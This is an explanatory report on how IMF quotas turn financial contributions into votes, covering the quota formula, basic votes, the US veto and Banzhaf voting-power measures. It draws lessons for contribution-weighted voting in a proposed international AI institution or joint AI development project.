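# IMF quotas and votes as a precedent for contribution-weighted voting in an international AI institution

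## What the IMF is and why it matters to plans for an international AI body

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of 191 countries that monitors the world's monetary system and lends to members that run short of foreign currency. Delegates to a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, adopted its founding treaty in July 1944. Each member pays in a sum of money, called its quota, and members with larger quotas have more votes.

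Some proposals for an international AI body (meaning any intergovernmental institution that develops, funds or regulates artificial intelligence) would also tie votes to contributions. The Fund has done this for about eighty years, during which some of its large contributors declined and other countries rose, so its history offers evidence of how such an arrangement works over time.

### What the Fund does and who runs it

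The IMF's founding treaty, the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, gives it three main jobs: examining its members' economic policies, lending to them, and providing technical help. The *International Monetary Fund Annual Report 2025* (2025) records 133 country reviews in the financial year, $63 billion of financing for 20 countries, and $382 million spent on advice and training.

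The loans are for balance-of-payments trouble, when a country cannot get enough foreign currency to pay for its imports and foreign debts. The borrower formally buys other members' currencies with its own and must buy its own currency back later, usually within five years. Much of the money comes from quotas, so a member is both a part-owner of the Fund and a potential borrower. A member's quota determines what it must contribute, its votes (together with a small equal allotment that every member gets) and its share when the Fund hands out new reserves (IMF, 2026). The quota also guides how much the member may borrow.

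Formal authority rests with the Board of Governors. Each member appoints one governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and the governors normally meet once a year. They admit new members, approve changes to quotas and amend the treaty. Each governor casts all of their country's votes. Under the IMF's treaty, a meeting needs a majority of the governors, and those present must together hold at least two thirds of all votes, so neither a large group of small countries nor a few big ones can hold a valid meeting alone.

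The Executive Board, whose 25 directors meet several times a week, handles the IMF's day-to-day business. According to the IMF's *Executive Directors & Management Team*, the directors approve financing and discuss the effects of each member's economic policies. The Managing Director, who heads the staff, chairs the board and votes only to break a tie. Most decisions need a majority of the votes cast. The treaty sets higher thresholds for others, such as 70 percent of all votes to set the Fund's rates of charge on its loans and 85 percent to change quotas. The United States can block a quota change alone. Formal votes are rare because the directors look for consensus first, presumably with a fair idea of how a vote would turn out.

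The Fund has 191 members and 25 directors, so most countries share one. The United States and China each have a director to themselves. Most other countries form groups called constituencies, each of which elects one director every two years. Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay shared a director in April 2026, according to a list from the Development Committee (2026), a joint ministerial committee of the Fund and the World Bank.

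A director who represents several countries must cast all their votes as a block, even if the countries disagree. The IMF's *Appendix IV. Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists one constituency that includes Belgium, with 65,571 votes, and Montenegro, with 2,069. If Montenegro had objected to a loan that their director supported, its votes would still have counted in favour of the loan.

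Adding a seat to the IMF's executive board is easier than redistributing votes. Until 2024 the 45 member countries of sub-Saharan Africa shared two directors. Business Today NG's *IMF expands executive board to 25* reported that the governors approved a 25th chair that July and the 45 countries regrouped into three constituencies. The IMF (2024) explained that groups of 22 or 23 countries would now be better able to voice their different concerns. The reform gave African governments another director and more staff, but it did not change their quotas and therefore did not change their votes.

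Venezuela's recent case shows how the Fund counts members by voting weight. In 2019 the Fund suspended its dealings with Venezuela because its members disagreed about who the country's government was. It resumed them in April 2026. The IMF (2026) described the test as whether members with more than 50 percent of all votes recognised or dealt with the administration of Acting President Rodríguez in their own relations with the country. Nobody held a formal vote, but the Fund added up the votes of those governments, whereas another organisation might have counted each government equally. The result reopened Venezuela's access to reserves worth about $4.9 billion.

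### The Special Drawing Right

Part of those reserves consisted of Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), which the Fund also uses to state quotas. An SDR is a reserve asset that the Fund created in 1969. It is not a currency and cannot be used to buy goods, according to the IMF's *Special Drawing Rights*, but a government that holds SDRs can exchange them with other members for dollars, euros or another usable currency. The SDR's value is based on a basket of five currencies (the dollar, euro, renminbi, yen and pound). The IMF's *SDR Valuation* put one SDR at about $1.37 on 7 August 2026.

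The SDR is also the Fund's unit of account, and the treaty expresses every quota in SDRs. When the Fund creates SDRs in a general allocation, it distributes them in proportion to quotas, so disputes about quotas are partly disputes about money. The largest allocation so far, in August 2021, came to about SDR 456 billion. A member with 1 percent of all quotas received roughly SDR 4.6 billion, then worth about $6.5 billion.

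### Three ways to count votes

International organisations mostly use one of three voting rules. Under unanimity, any member can block a decision. Under one vote per state, a decision needs a majority or a larger share, such as two thirds. Under weighted voting, a member's number of votes depends on its stake, which may be measured by its trade in a commodity or, as at the IMF, largely by the money it puts in.

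Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) puts the split between voting rules in the decades after the Second World War at around 45 percent majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. The overview, from a research group that studies advanced AI, is a rough note that took about 20 hours to produce and draws heavily on conversations with language models, so its details deserve some caution. The broad argument comes from published scholarship.

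That argument depends on a distinction between decision costs and exploitation costs, which the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes set out in 2014. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to get enough states to agree. Exploitation costs are what a state loses when others outvote it. Unanimity keeps exploitation costs low because any state can block a decision, but this also makes decisions slow. A simple majority makes decisions easy to reach, but a state that expects to be outvoted has good reason not to join. Raising the threshold to two thirds or three quarters gives states some protection but makes decisions somewhat slower.

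Weighting votes by contribution shifts risk from large contributors to small ones. Suppose one country pays 40 percent of an organisation's budget and fifty others pay the rest. With equal votes, the fifty can decide how to spend the large payer's money, and the large payer may well decline to join. With 40 percent of the votes, it faces less risk, but the others face more because it needs only a few allies to outvote everyone else. According to Forethought, powerful states join weighted bodies more readily, but weaker states are more exposed and members comply less well with the body's decisions.

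The overview's main example of a powerful state staying away is the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining. The United States wanted weighted votes there, did not get them in the 1994 agreement, and never joined. Forethought only tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out for this reason, and its absence could have several causes.

Western powers did, however, accept equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 trade arrangement, because it was mostly a place to negotiate and any country could easily leave. They also accepted equal votes in the United Nations General Assembly, after making sure that its resolutions would not be binding. Powerful states seem to insist on weighted votes mainly where an organisation can spend their money or constrain what they do.

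Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, yet some of them continued to support it in development banks and in the agreements that managed trade in commodities. They may tolerate a small share of the votes in a body whose main purpose is to lend to its weaker members. An AI body might not lend at all, which is a reason for caution in applying the Fund's example to it.

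### Which AI bodies could use weighted votes

Proposals for AI bodies differ widely in what the body would do. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to emergency response. They left open, among other questions, whether such institutions should decide by consensus or simple majority, and did not include weighting by contribution as an option in that question. A discussion of voting needs to distinguish only three kinds of body.

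A forum for cooperation brings governments together to share evidence or agree on principles. A common model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments and works by consensus. Taking part in such a forum costs governments little and commits them to little, so there is little reason to weight their votes.

A regulator sets rules and checks whether countries follow them. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Its members have one vote each, with a two-thirds threshold for the budget and some other matters, but 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. A regulator mainly needs its members to submit to the rules, and the money they contribute is a poor measure of whether they do. If votes followed contributions, the richest countries under inspection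 would have the most say over the inspections.

A joint development project builds AI systems with its members' pooled resources. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan for one led by the United States, which would develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Other members would have a real say over a limited set of decisions.

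Weighted voting suits the development project best. Training the most advanced systems is very expensive, and governments asked for large sums will want control over how the project uses them. Weighted voting has also tended to appear in organisations with a narrow task and an obvious measure of each member's stake. The commodity organisations founded after the First World War could measure this by exports and imports. A project with a common budget can use payments, although an AI project would have to decide how to value contributions in kind, such as chips, electricity or researchers' work.

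ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, is perhaps the closest existing case. According to Forethought, the European Union has 45.6 percent of the votes, in line with its contribution, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1 percent each. China and India each accepted a voting share one-fifth the size of Europe's in a costly technology project. They had a strong safeguard, since the budget, the choice of Director-General, the admission of new members and changes to cost-sharing all require unanimity.

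Still, an expensive joint project can work without weighted votes. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member one vote, though outside observers pressed for weighting when it was founded. Its members are mostly European states with similar interests, and an AI project that brought together strategic rivals could not count on that. Forethought's author thinks weighting would probably be workable among Western allies, but says this could be wrong if states accept weighting only in lending institutions, or only where members contribute substantial sums. Members of a joint AI project would probably contribute substantial sums, but the project would not be a lending institution.

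### The question for a country that is catching up

In late 2026 the United States leads in AI. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly released models, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download and run are some months behind. The plan in Forethought's series builds on this lead and would let the United States "call the shots day to day".

A country with no prospect of building such systems itself may readily accept a small share in a leading project. The choice is harder for a rising power, whose economic or technical weight is growing faster than its formal share of votes. It would probably be offered a junior share, too small to decide or block important matters alone, in a body where another member could. The terms would reflect its position on the day of signing.

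The Fund's first quotas, set in 1944, show how quickly shares based on countries' relative standing can become outdated. The United Kingdom was assigned $1,300 million, more than China's $550 million and India's $400 million combined. Updating such shares depends on the consent of members who stand to lose by the change. A country that is behind in AI but gaining would have to decide whether to accept a junior share on those terms or stay outside and keep building.

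## How a financial contribution becomes a share of votes

A member's quota governs most of its votes, as well as its payments, its borrowing and its share of new SDRs. *Fund Finances*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, gives this overlap as one reason members fight so hard over quota increases.

If the Fund gives larger quotas to countries that are likely to need loans, those countries gain votes and can borrow more, but the Fund may gain little money it can lend. Members normally pay three quarters of a quota in their own currency, and many currencies are useless to a government that is short of dollars. Of the roughly SDR 90 billion that members had subscribed by the end of 1989, about SDR 29 billion was in currencies the Fund could not use for lending, but it earned votes at the same rate as dollars.

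Limits on borrowing are multiples of the quota, and the multiples can be large. In July 2024 the Fund approved a four-year programme for Ethiopia worth about $3.4 billion. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) reported that this was 850 percent of Ethiopia's quota. A government that borrows on this scale may well care more about the multiple than about its votes.

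### The formula

The Fund has a formula for what each member's share of quotas should be. The current version dates from 2008 and uses four variables, each measured as the member's share of the world total:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

- **GDP** is the size of the economy, averaged over three years. Gu and Liu (2022), in *Shareholding Formulas in International Financial Institutions*, explain that it blends two measures. GDP at market exchange rates counts for 60 percent, and GDP at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, counts for 40 percent.
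- **Openness** is the sum of what a country pays to and receives from the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
- **Variability** is how far a country's receipts from abroad and its net capital flows swing around their trend, over thirteen years.
- **Reserves** are the government's holdings of foreign currency, gold and SDRs, averaged over twelve months.

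The variables reflect the different purposes of a quota. GDP and reserves represent a country's ability to contribute, variability represents its risk of needing a loan, and openness represents how closely it is tied to the world economy. The IMF staff paper *Alternative Quota Formulas* (2001) proposed dropping reserves because they no longer indicated much about either ability to contribute or need to borrow. The 2008 formula still included reserves but gave them the smallest weight.

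A hypothetical country with 4 percent of world GDP, 2 percent of openness, 2 percent of variability and 10 percent of reserves would have a weighted score of 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5, or 3.4 percent. The Fund then raises every member's score to the power 0.95 and rescales the results to total 100 percent. This narrows the gaps between members, so a country whose score is 200 times another's ends up with about 153 times the other's calculated quota share.

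The formula's result is not binding. The IMF's treaty does not specify how to determine quotas, and according to the 2001 staff paper, the Executive Board had never formally adopted a method. A member's calculated quota share is therefore a guide, and its actual share is negotiated. The Fund publishes new data for the formula every year, but quotas change only when the members agree to change them. For some countries, most of all China, the calculated share is far from the actual one.

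Even when members use the formula, quota shares change slowly, because members usually apply it to only part of an increase. The Bank of England's *The financial structure and operations of the International Monetary Fund* describes an increase in the early 1980s from SDR 61.1 billion to about SDR 90 billion. Members divided 40 percent of the increase according to existing quotas and 60 percent according to the formulas then in use. A country with 2 percent of quotas but a calculated quota share of 4 percent would have ended up with about 2.4 percent. In the late 1990s, members distributed three quarters of the increase according to existing quotas. The IMF staff called the formulas' effect on the actual distribution "modest".

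### A formula fitted to its answer

Raymond Mikesell, an economist at the US Treasury, wrote the first quota formula in 1943. In a 1994 memoir, he recalled that his superior, Harry Dexter White, had told him roughly how the quotas should rank, with the United States first, followed by its main wartime allies, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Mikesell adjusted the weights and the trade figures until the formula gave that order.

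He wrote his memoir half a century after the event, but IMF staff cite it in their paper and accept its main point. According to the IMF, the choice of variables and weights reflected "preconceived notions" about the size of the Fund and of its members' economies, and negotiators then adjusted the results further to win wide support. Minutes quoted by the Bretton Woods Committee, an American group that follows the Fund and the World Bank, show the American delegates making such adjustments in 1944. China got a larger quota than India. One of the delegates had seen no reason for this in trade but argued that, to beat Japan, "we have got to keep China happy".

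Later revisions also started from the existing quotas. In 1962–63 the staff changed the formula and added others, partly to help small exporters of raw materials and partly to keep the results for most other countries reasonably in line with their existing quotas. For a time the Fund ran each of five formulas on two sets of data. When the staff tested simpler replacements in 2001, the choice of weights again determined which countries gained. Simple weighted sums came close to the existing distribution only if variability had a large weight. More equal weights gave a larger share to the advanced economies, which produced most of the world's GDP.

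The founders of a joint AI project would have the same freedom in weighing money against contributions in kind, and could choose weights that produce a ranking they had already agreed on. A country invited to join should probably look at the ranking first and treat the formula as an explanation of it.

### From quota to votes

A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus the basic votes that every member gets.

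Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it 3,007 votes. Yaregal puts its total at 4,459, so the other 1,452 votes, about a third of the total, must be basic votes. The United States has a quota of SDR 82,994.2 million, according to Intelpoint's *The U.S. holds the largest IMF quota at 82.99 billion SDRs*. That quota gives it 829,942 votes, and the same 1,452 basic votes add almost nothing.

| | Ethiopia | United States |
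|---|---|---|
| Quota (SDR million) | 300.7 | 82,994.2 |
| Votes from quota | 3,007 | 829,942 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| Total votes | 4,459 | 831,394 |
| Share of all quotas | 0.06% | 17.42% |
| Voting share | 0.09% | 16.49% |
| Quota per vote (SDR) | about 67,400 | about 99,800 |

Each member has 1,452 basic votes because a rule sets basic votes at a fixed share of all votes, which Gu and Liu give as 5.502 percent. Quotas total about SDR 476.4 billion, or 4.764 million votes, so there are about 277,000 basic votes to divide equally among 191 members. In an IMF list from April 2017, the United States had 831,407 votes, 13 more than now, on the same quota. The Fund had two fewer members then, so each received slightly more basic votes.

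The founders gave each IMF member 250 basic votes as a concession to the principle of one vote per state. This fixed number worked badly for small countries because it stayed the same as quotas grew. According to the IMF history, basic votes would have made up 11.1 percent of the total in 1944 but had shrunk to 4 percent by 1989. Members would have needed about 740 each to restore the original balance, and the treaty had no provision for changing the number. An amendment later replaced the fixed number with a percentage of total votes, so quota increases no longer reduce the share of basic votes.

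Other institutions have chosen different percentages for basic votes. Gu and Liu report that these votes make up 12 percent of the total at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and 20 percent at the Asian Development Bank, while the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development has none. If basic votes made up 20 percent of the IMF's total, Ethiopia's voting share would rise only from 0.09 to about 0.16 percent. The American share would fall to about 14 percent, so the United States could no longer block a quota change alone.

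### Why a member cannot simply pay more

Members' votes seem to follow their financial contributions closely. The link is weaker when a member wants to contribute more, because the other members have to agree. Raising one country's share reduces the shares of the rest, and the change needs 85 percent of the total voting power.

A member may ask the Fund to review its quota at any time, but from 1970 the Fund normally postponed such requests until the next general review of all quotas. The IMF history, which runs to the end of the 1980s, names only two exceptions: China in 1980, after the People's Republic took over the country's seat, and Saudi Arabia in 1981.

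Contributing less is much easier than contributing more. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's government was occupied with rebuilding the economy and with the war against Iraq, and it turned down two quota increases in the early 1980s. As other members' quotas grew, Iran's fell from the fourteenth largest to the twenty-seventh.

The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, comes much closer to selling votes. In its twentieth funding round, according to Gu and Liu, countries that do not borrow from it received additional votes at a flat price of $17,670 each. To protect the borrowers' voting power, members agreed to raise the borrowers' combined share of votes to 20.5 percent.

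The difference matters to a country that is growing richer. Under a rule like the Association's, it can gain votes by paying more, but under the IMF's rule, countries that would lose voting share can refuse its offer to pay more. An AI project could use either rule and call it "contribution-weighted voting", so a country promised such voting would still need to know which rule applies.

### Loans without votes

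The Fund also borrows from its members, but these loans carry no votes. Ranck and Smith, in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, describe two kinds. The New Arrangements to Borrow are a standing credit line from a group of members that the Fund can use when quotas are not enough. Bilateral loans are temporary agreements between the Fund and a single country.

Gu and Liu counted SDR 477 billion in quotas in 2022, along with SDR 361 billion in multilateral credit lines and SDR 135 billion in bilateral ones. Credit lines carry no votes, so about half of the money that members had promised the Fund earned them none. There is a case for treating a loan differently from a permanent subscription, because a lender receives interest and expects its money back. But the Fund depends on both, and a government that lends a lot may reasonably feel that it has paid for a say.

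Saudi Arabia was in this position in the late 1970s. It had joined in 1957 with a quota of $10 million, the seventh smallest among 62 members. Oil then made it rich, and it became one of the Fund's main lenders. It provided a credit line of SDR 1.9 billion for a lending facility that opened in 1979, while the United States provided SDR 1.45 billion. At the time Saudi Arabia had 1.5 percent of quotas and the United States had 21.5 percent.

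Because its lending had made it one of the Fund's two largest creditors, Saudi Arabia could appoint its own executive director in 1978 and no longer had to share one. Getting a larger vote took longer. In 1980 the Fund's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, was looking for SDR 6–7 billion a year in new loans to the Fund. Saudi Arabia had a current account surplus of about $40 billion a year, by far the largest in the world. Its government was willing to lend but called its quota "extremely unsatisfactory". It asked for the same ratio of actual to calculated quota that members had on average, which meant roughly doubling its quota to SDR 2.1 billion.

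That would have put Saudi Arabia sixth, ahead of Canada and Italy. Some of the large industrial countries objected and tried to place it first below Italy, then between Italy and Canada. De Larosière appealed directly to the US Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, and the opposition gave way. The Executive Board approved the full increase on 27 March 1981. Six weeks later Saudi Arabia signed an agreement to lend the Fund SDR 8 billion, possibly the largest loan in history until then.

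The loan itself carried no votes. A quota subscription of SDR 8 billion would have brought 80,000 votes, whereas the quota increase brought about 10,600. But the loan gave Saudi Arabia a strong bargaining position while the Fund needed money. The IMF history calls the request for a larger quota reasonable on its merits, so Saudi Arabia might have got an increase without the loan, though probably later and perhaps a smaller one. Rising powers lent to the Fund again in 2009 and 2012, when they too wanted larger quotas.

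A member that leases chips or data centres to an AI project under a separate contract could be in a similar position if the project counted only cash subscriptions towards votes. It would be safest for the member to settle how many votes its contribution is worth before signing the lease.

### The price of a vote in a poor country

Every member pays the same SDR 100,000 for each vote beyond its basic ones. In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) found that poor countries pay far more per vote relative to the size of their economies.

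The two economists assembled records of contributions, votes and spending for more than 60 international organisations from 1920 onwards, many from undigitised annual reports. They ranked countries by GDP per person and split them into five groups, each with a fifth of the world's population. The richest group includes the United States, Japan and Germany, and the poorest includes Afghanistan, Cameroon and Myanmar. For each group they calculated the cost of 1 percent of the votes as a percentage of GDP. At the IMF this cost was about 26 times higher for the poorest group than for the richest, and at the World Bank it was about 21 times higher. The richest group holds close to 70 percent of the IMF's votes.

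Much of the 26-fold gap arises because one percent of the IMF's votes corresponds to a quota of about SDR 5 billion whoever holds them, and that is a larger share of a small economy than of a large one. Anything with a single world price would show a similar gap. In absolute terms, basic votes make each vote cheaper for small countries, and Ethiopia pays about two thirds as much per vote as the United States.

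The history of the formula suggests that rich countries hold most of the votes because the countries that were powerful in 1944 gave themselves large quotas, and changing quotas has needed their consent ever since. This explanation is simpler than the one Druschke and Nievas suggest, which is that votes are cheap for rich countries. Their explanation is also doubtful because members cannot buy as many votes as they like.

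Druschke and Nievas also report a result that does not depend on the common price. They compared what countries have actually paid in with their GDP and found that the poorest group has paid in more, relative to its economy, than the richest. They describe this as exploitation of the poor by the rich. But a quota that is large relative to a country's GDP also gives it more votes relative to its GDP, and more room to borrow. The poorest countries are therefore not short of votes for the size of their economies, though they are very short of votes for the size of their populations. Druschke and Nievas estimate that a citizen of a rich country has about 14 times the representation of a citizen of a poorer one. The disagreement is mostly about whether votes should follow economies or people, which cannot be settled with data on costs.

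A quota is also more like a deposit than a fee. Since a treaty amendment in 1978, the Fund has paid interest on the reserve assets that members hand over in a quota increase, and members can withdraw those assets without having to repay them. Ranck and Smith note that the US Treasury treats its quota as an interest-bearing reserve asset. A joint AI project would spend its members' money on chips and electricity and could not give it back, so a uniform price per vote would burden poorer members much more than it does at the IMF.

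Druschke and Nievas also found that developing countries in a defence alliance with at least one G7 member received about 177 percent more IMF lending than others, after allowing for GDP, population and the year. The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies that together hold about 41 percent of IMF votes. They found no such pattern in the United Nations system, where votes depend much less on money. They warn against treating the link as strict proof of cause, because it weakens when they follow the same country over time and because G7 allies may differ from other countries in how often they ask for loans. The finding is still a reason for a junior member of an AI project to want its access to the project's systems written into the founding treaty, where a later vote could not easily remove it.

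## Voting share, voting power and the United States' veto

The United States has 16.49 percent of the IMF's votes. The other members can outvote it on most questions, but they cannot change quotas or amend the IMF's treaty without its support, because those decisions require a larger majority.

### What needs 50, 70 and 85 percent

The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists the main decisions that need more than a simple majority.

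| Threshold | Examples | Share needed to block | Can the United States block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of votes cast | Approving a loan, admitting a member, choosing the Managing Director | Half of votes cast | No |
| 70% of all votes | Setting interest rates on loans and SDRs, postponing a repayment, suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30% | No |
| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas, creating SDRs, selling gold, expelling a member, amending the treaty | More than 15% | Yes |

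Two of the decisions in the last row also need a minimum number of countries. Expelling a member takes a majority of the governors, and an amendment takes three fifths of the members.

The two higher thresholds are percentages of all votes, including those not cast. An abstention has no effect on an ordinary decision, but on a quota change it counts the same as a vote against.

A change to IMF quotas requires 85 percent of the total votes. The United States has 16.49 percent, so the other 190 members, with 83.51 percent, cannot pass a change without it. Any voting share above 15 percent is enough for a veto, and no other member has one that large. Japan has the next largest share, at 6.14 percent.

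At the 70 percent threshold, the United States would need partners with another 13.5 percent of the votes to block a decision. Japan and China, which have the next-largest shares, together hold only 12.2 percent, so it would need at least three partners.

When a decision requires a simple majority, the United States, with 16.49 percent of the votes, is the largest voter but needs allies to pass or block anything. It has many likely allies. The G7 countries have 41.2 percent of the votes, and adding Spain, the Netherlands, South Korea, Australia, Belgium and Switzerland brings the total to just over half. If all 13 of these rich countries agreed, they could approve or refuse a loan without anyone else's support.

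Whether a member's voting share gives it a veto depends on the threshold for the decision. According to Forethought, the World Bank's main lending arm requires 85 percent of votes to amend its treaty and 75 percent to increase its capital. A member with 16.5 percent of the votes could therefore block an amendment alone but would need other members' votes to block a capital increase.

### How the veto survived a falling share

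The United States wanted a veto from the start. During the planning of the Fund in 1943, the British wanted a simple majority for every decision, while the Americans wanted a few major decisions to require four fifths of the votes. *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech 2002) puts the American share of the votes at that time at 33 percent, far more than the 20 percent needed to block them.

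John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, thought the Americans were making a mistake because a high threshold would give a veto to any small group of countries with enough votes, which might use it against the United States. Gold-producing countries, for instance, might stop the Americans from raising the gold value of the dollar. In a letter to the economist Jacob Viner, he wrote that the rule would limit the Americans' power to make changes as much as it increased their power to prevent them.

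The Americans got their way. The original treaty, as published by GovInfo, the US government's document service, required four fifths of all votes for any change in quotas, as well as the consent of the member whose quota was to change. The consent rule protects the size of a member's quota but not its voting share, which falls whenever other members' quotas grow faster.

The American share fell, and the voting threshold rose in stages to preserve the veto. Leech dates the increase from 80 to 85 percent to 1969 and explains it as a way for the United States to contribute less and still block decisions. By 1976, a general review of quotas required 85 percent, but treaty amendments and some other decisions still required 80.

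The rest of the change came from an agreement among members to double the major oil exporters' share of quotas without reducing the share of other developing countries, which meant that the industrial countries had to accept a smaller share. Gold (1976), then the Fund's general counsel, describes the agreement in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund*. The industrial countries' combined voting share was to fall from 57.74 to 55.09 percent, while the oil exporters' share would rise from 5.49 to 9.90 percent.

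The American voting share was to drop from 20.75 to 19.96 percent. At a threshold of 80 percent, this would have been 0.04 percentage points too small for a veto, and each new member would have reduced the share a little more. The United States agreed to the cut on the understanding that the remaining 80 percent thresholds would become 85 percent.

| | US voting share | Threshold for amending the treaty | US share above the level needed to block |
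|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 33% | 80% | 13 points |
| 1976, before the bargain | 20.75% | 80% | 0.75 points |
| After the bargain | 19.96% | 85% | 4.96 points |
| 1999 | 17.55% | 85% | 2.55 points |
| Now | 16.49% | 85% | 1.49 points |

The same amendment replaced a variety of special thresholds with two, 70 and 85 percent, with one exception. According to Gold, it also greatly increased the number of decisions that needed them. The United States therefore gained a veto over more subjects, while giving up less than one percentage point of its voting share. The oil exporters also benefited, and they might not have got their votes on any other terms.

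The United States can also use its veto to keep the veto. Members would have to amend the treaty to lower the threshold, and an amendment takes 85 percent of the votes. If the US quota stayed the same, other members would need about 500,000 more votes, roughly a tenth of today's total, to bring the American share down to 15 percent. Increasing their quotas also takes 85 percent of the votes. New members could reduce the American share without US consent because admitting them takes only a simple majority, but few countries remain outside the Fund.

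Later reforms have not removed the US veto. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) told members of the US Congress that the 2010 agreement would slightly reduce the American share but preserve the country's "unique veto power". In the next review, the United States used its position to block a redistribution that most members supported, according to *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019), an article by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for changes at the Fund. The other members settled for an American proposal to extend the Fund's credit lines, which carry no votes.

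### Measuring the power to change an outcome

A member's voting share is a poor guide to how often it can affect a result, which game theorists call its voting power. One of the most common measures of voting power is the Banzhaf index. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose invented its basic form in 1946, but it is named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, who reinvented it in the 1960s.

To calculate the index, list every possible coalition of members that might vote in favour of a proposal. A coalition wins if its votes reach the threshold. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Count the coalitions to which each member is critical, then divide by the total of these counts for all members:

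Banzhaf index of a member = coalitions to which it is critical ÷ sum of these counts over all members

In a hypothetical body, members A, B, C and D have 17, 30, 30 and 23 votes. At a simple majority, any two of B, C and D can pass a proposal, with 53 or 60 votes. A and one partner have at most 47 votes and lose. If A has two partners, they already have a majority without it. A can therefore never change a result, and its power index is zero despite its 17 votes. B, C and D are each critical to four winning coalitions, so each has a third of the power, although D has fewer votes than B or C.

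When a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, B, C and D have only 83 between them and need A as well. The only winning coalition contains all four members, and each is critical to it, so each has a quarter of the power. A's share of the power has risen from zero to a quarter, although it has the same number of votes as before.

At 70 percent each member also has a quarter of the power, but any three members can pass a proposal, so nobody has a veto. To tell such cases apart, Leech uses three measures from the sociologist James Coleman. The body's power to act is the proportion of all coalitions that win. A member's power to prevent action is the proportion of winning coalitions that it could defeat by leaving. Its power to initiate action is the proportion of losing coalitions that it could make win by joining.

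| | Simple majority | 70% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning coalitions, out of 16 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| A's Banzhaf index | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Index of B, C and D, each | 33.3% | 25% | 25% |
| A's power to prevent action | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| A's power to initiate action | 0 | 27% | 7% |

The last two rows illustrate Keynes's objection. When the threshold rises from 70 to 85 percent, A can always block a proposal but is much less likely to get one passed.

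A member can even gain power while losing votes. Suppose the four members redistribute their votes so that A has 16, B has 36, C has 26 and D has 22. A has lost a vote, but at a simple majority it can now win together with B, and its index rises from zero to one sixth. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, cites research from 1980 that found this effect in the Fund's reform of the 1970s, when the voting shares of 38 countries fell while their Banzhaf indices rose. A government offered 17 percent of the votes in an AI body would need to know the threshold and how the remaining 83 percent is divided to tell how much power that would give it.

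### Voting power in the IMF

Petróczy, an economist at Hungary's central bank, calculated the index for all 191 members of the Board of Governors at every threshold from 50 to 87 percent.

| | United States | Japan | China | Germany | India | Brazil | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting share | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.63% | 2.22% | 0.09% |
| Voting power at 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.43% | 2.05% | 0.08% |
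| Voting power at 85% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% | 2.58% | 0.15% |

When a decision needs a simple majority, the United States has considerably more power than its voting share suggests, while the other large members have slightly less. Member A had no power with 17 percent of the votes because it faced three large members, whereas the United States faces 190 members, most of which have tiny voting shares.

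The index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each government voted by tossing a coin. If 190 governments voted this way, their votes in favour would usually come to about half of their combined total, so a single member with 16.49 percent could often decide the outcome. Petróczy gives an extreme example in which one member has 20 percent of the votes and the others divide the rest equally. The large member has 48 percent of the power when there are 50 others and 98 percent when there are 200.

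The main rival measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on the order in which members might join a coalition. It gives the large member about 25 percent in both cases. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index because Leech's earlier work on company shareholders found that the Shapley–Shubik index understates the largest holder's influence. Even so, the gap between 25 and 98 percent is a reason not to take any one index too literally.

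The voting shares and the Banzhaf indices match best at a threshold of 58 or 59 percent, depending on how one measures the gap. At 58 percent, the United States' index is 16.93 percent, very close to its voting share. Petróczy suggests that members could bring voting power closer to voting share by changing the threshold, which is generally easier than redistributing votes. At the IMF, changing the threshold would be just as hard, because the treaty sets the thresholds and the United States would have to vote to give up its veto.

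The figures for the 85 percent threshold need more careful reading, because they give the United States the same voting power as Japan, China and Germany, although only the United States has a veto. Random coalitions rarely reach 85 percent, and the few that do tend to reach it narrowly, so losing Japan's 6 percent almost always takes them below the threshold, just as losing America's 16 percent does. In real negotiations, however, members can pass a quota change over Japan's objection if nearly everyone else agrees, but they can never pass one over an American objection.

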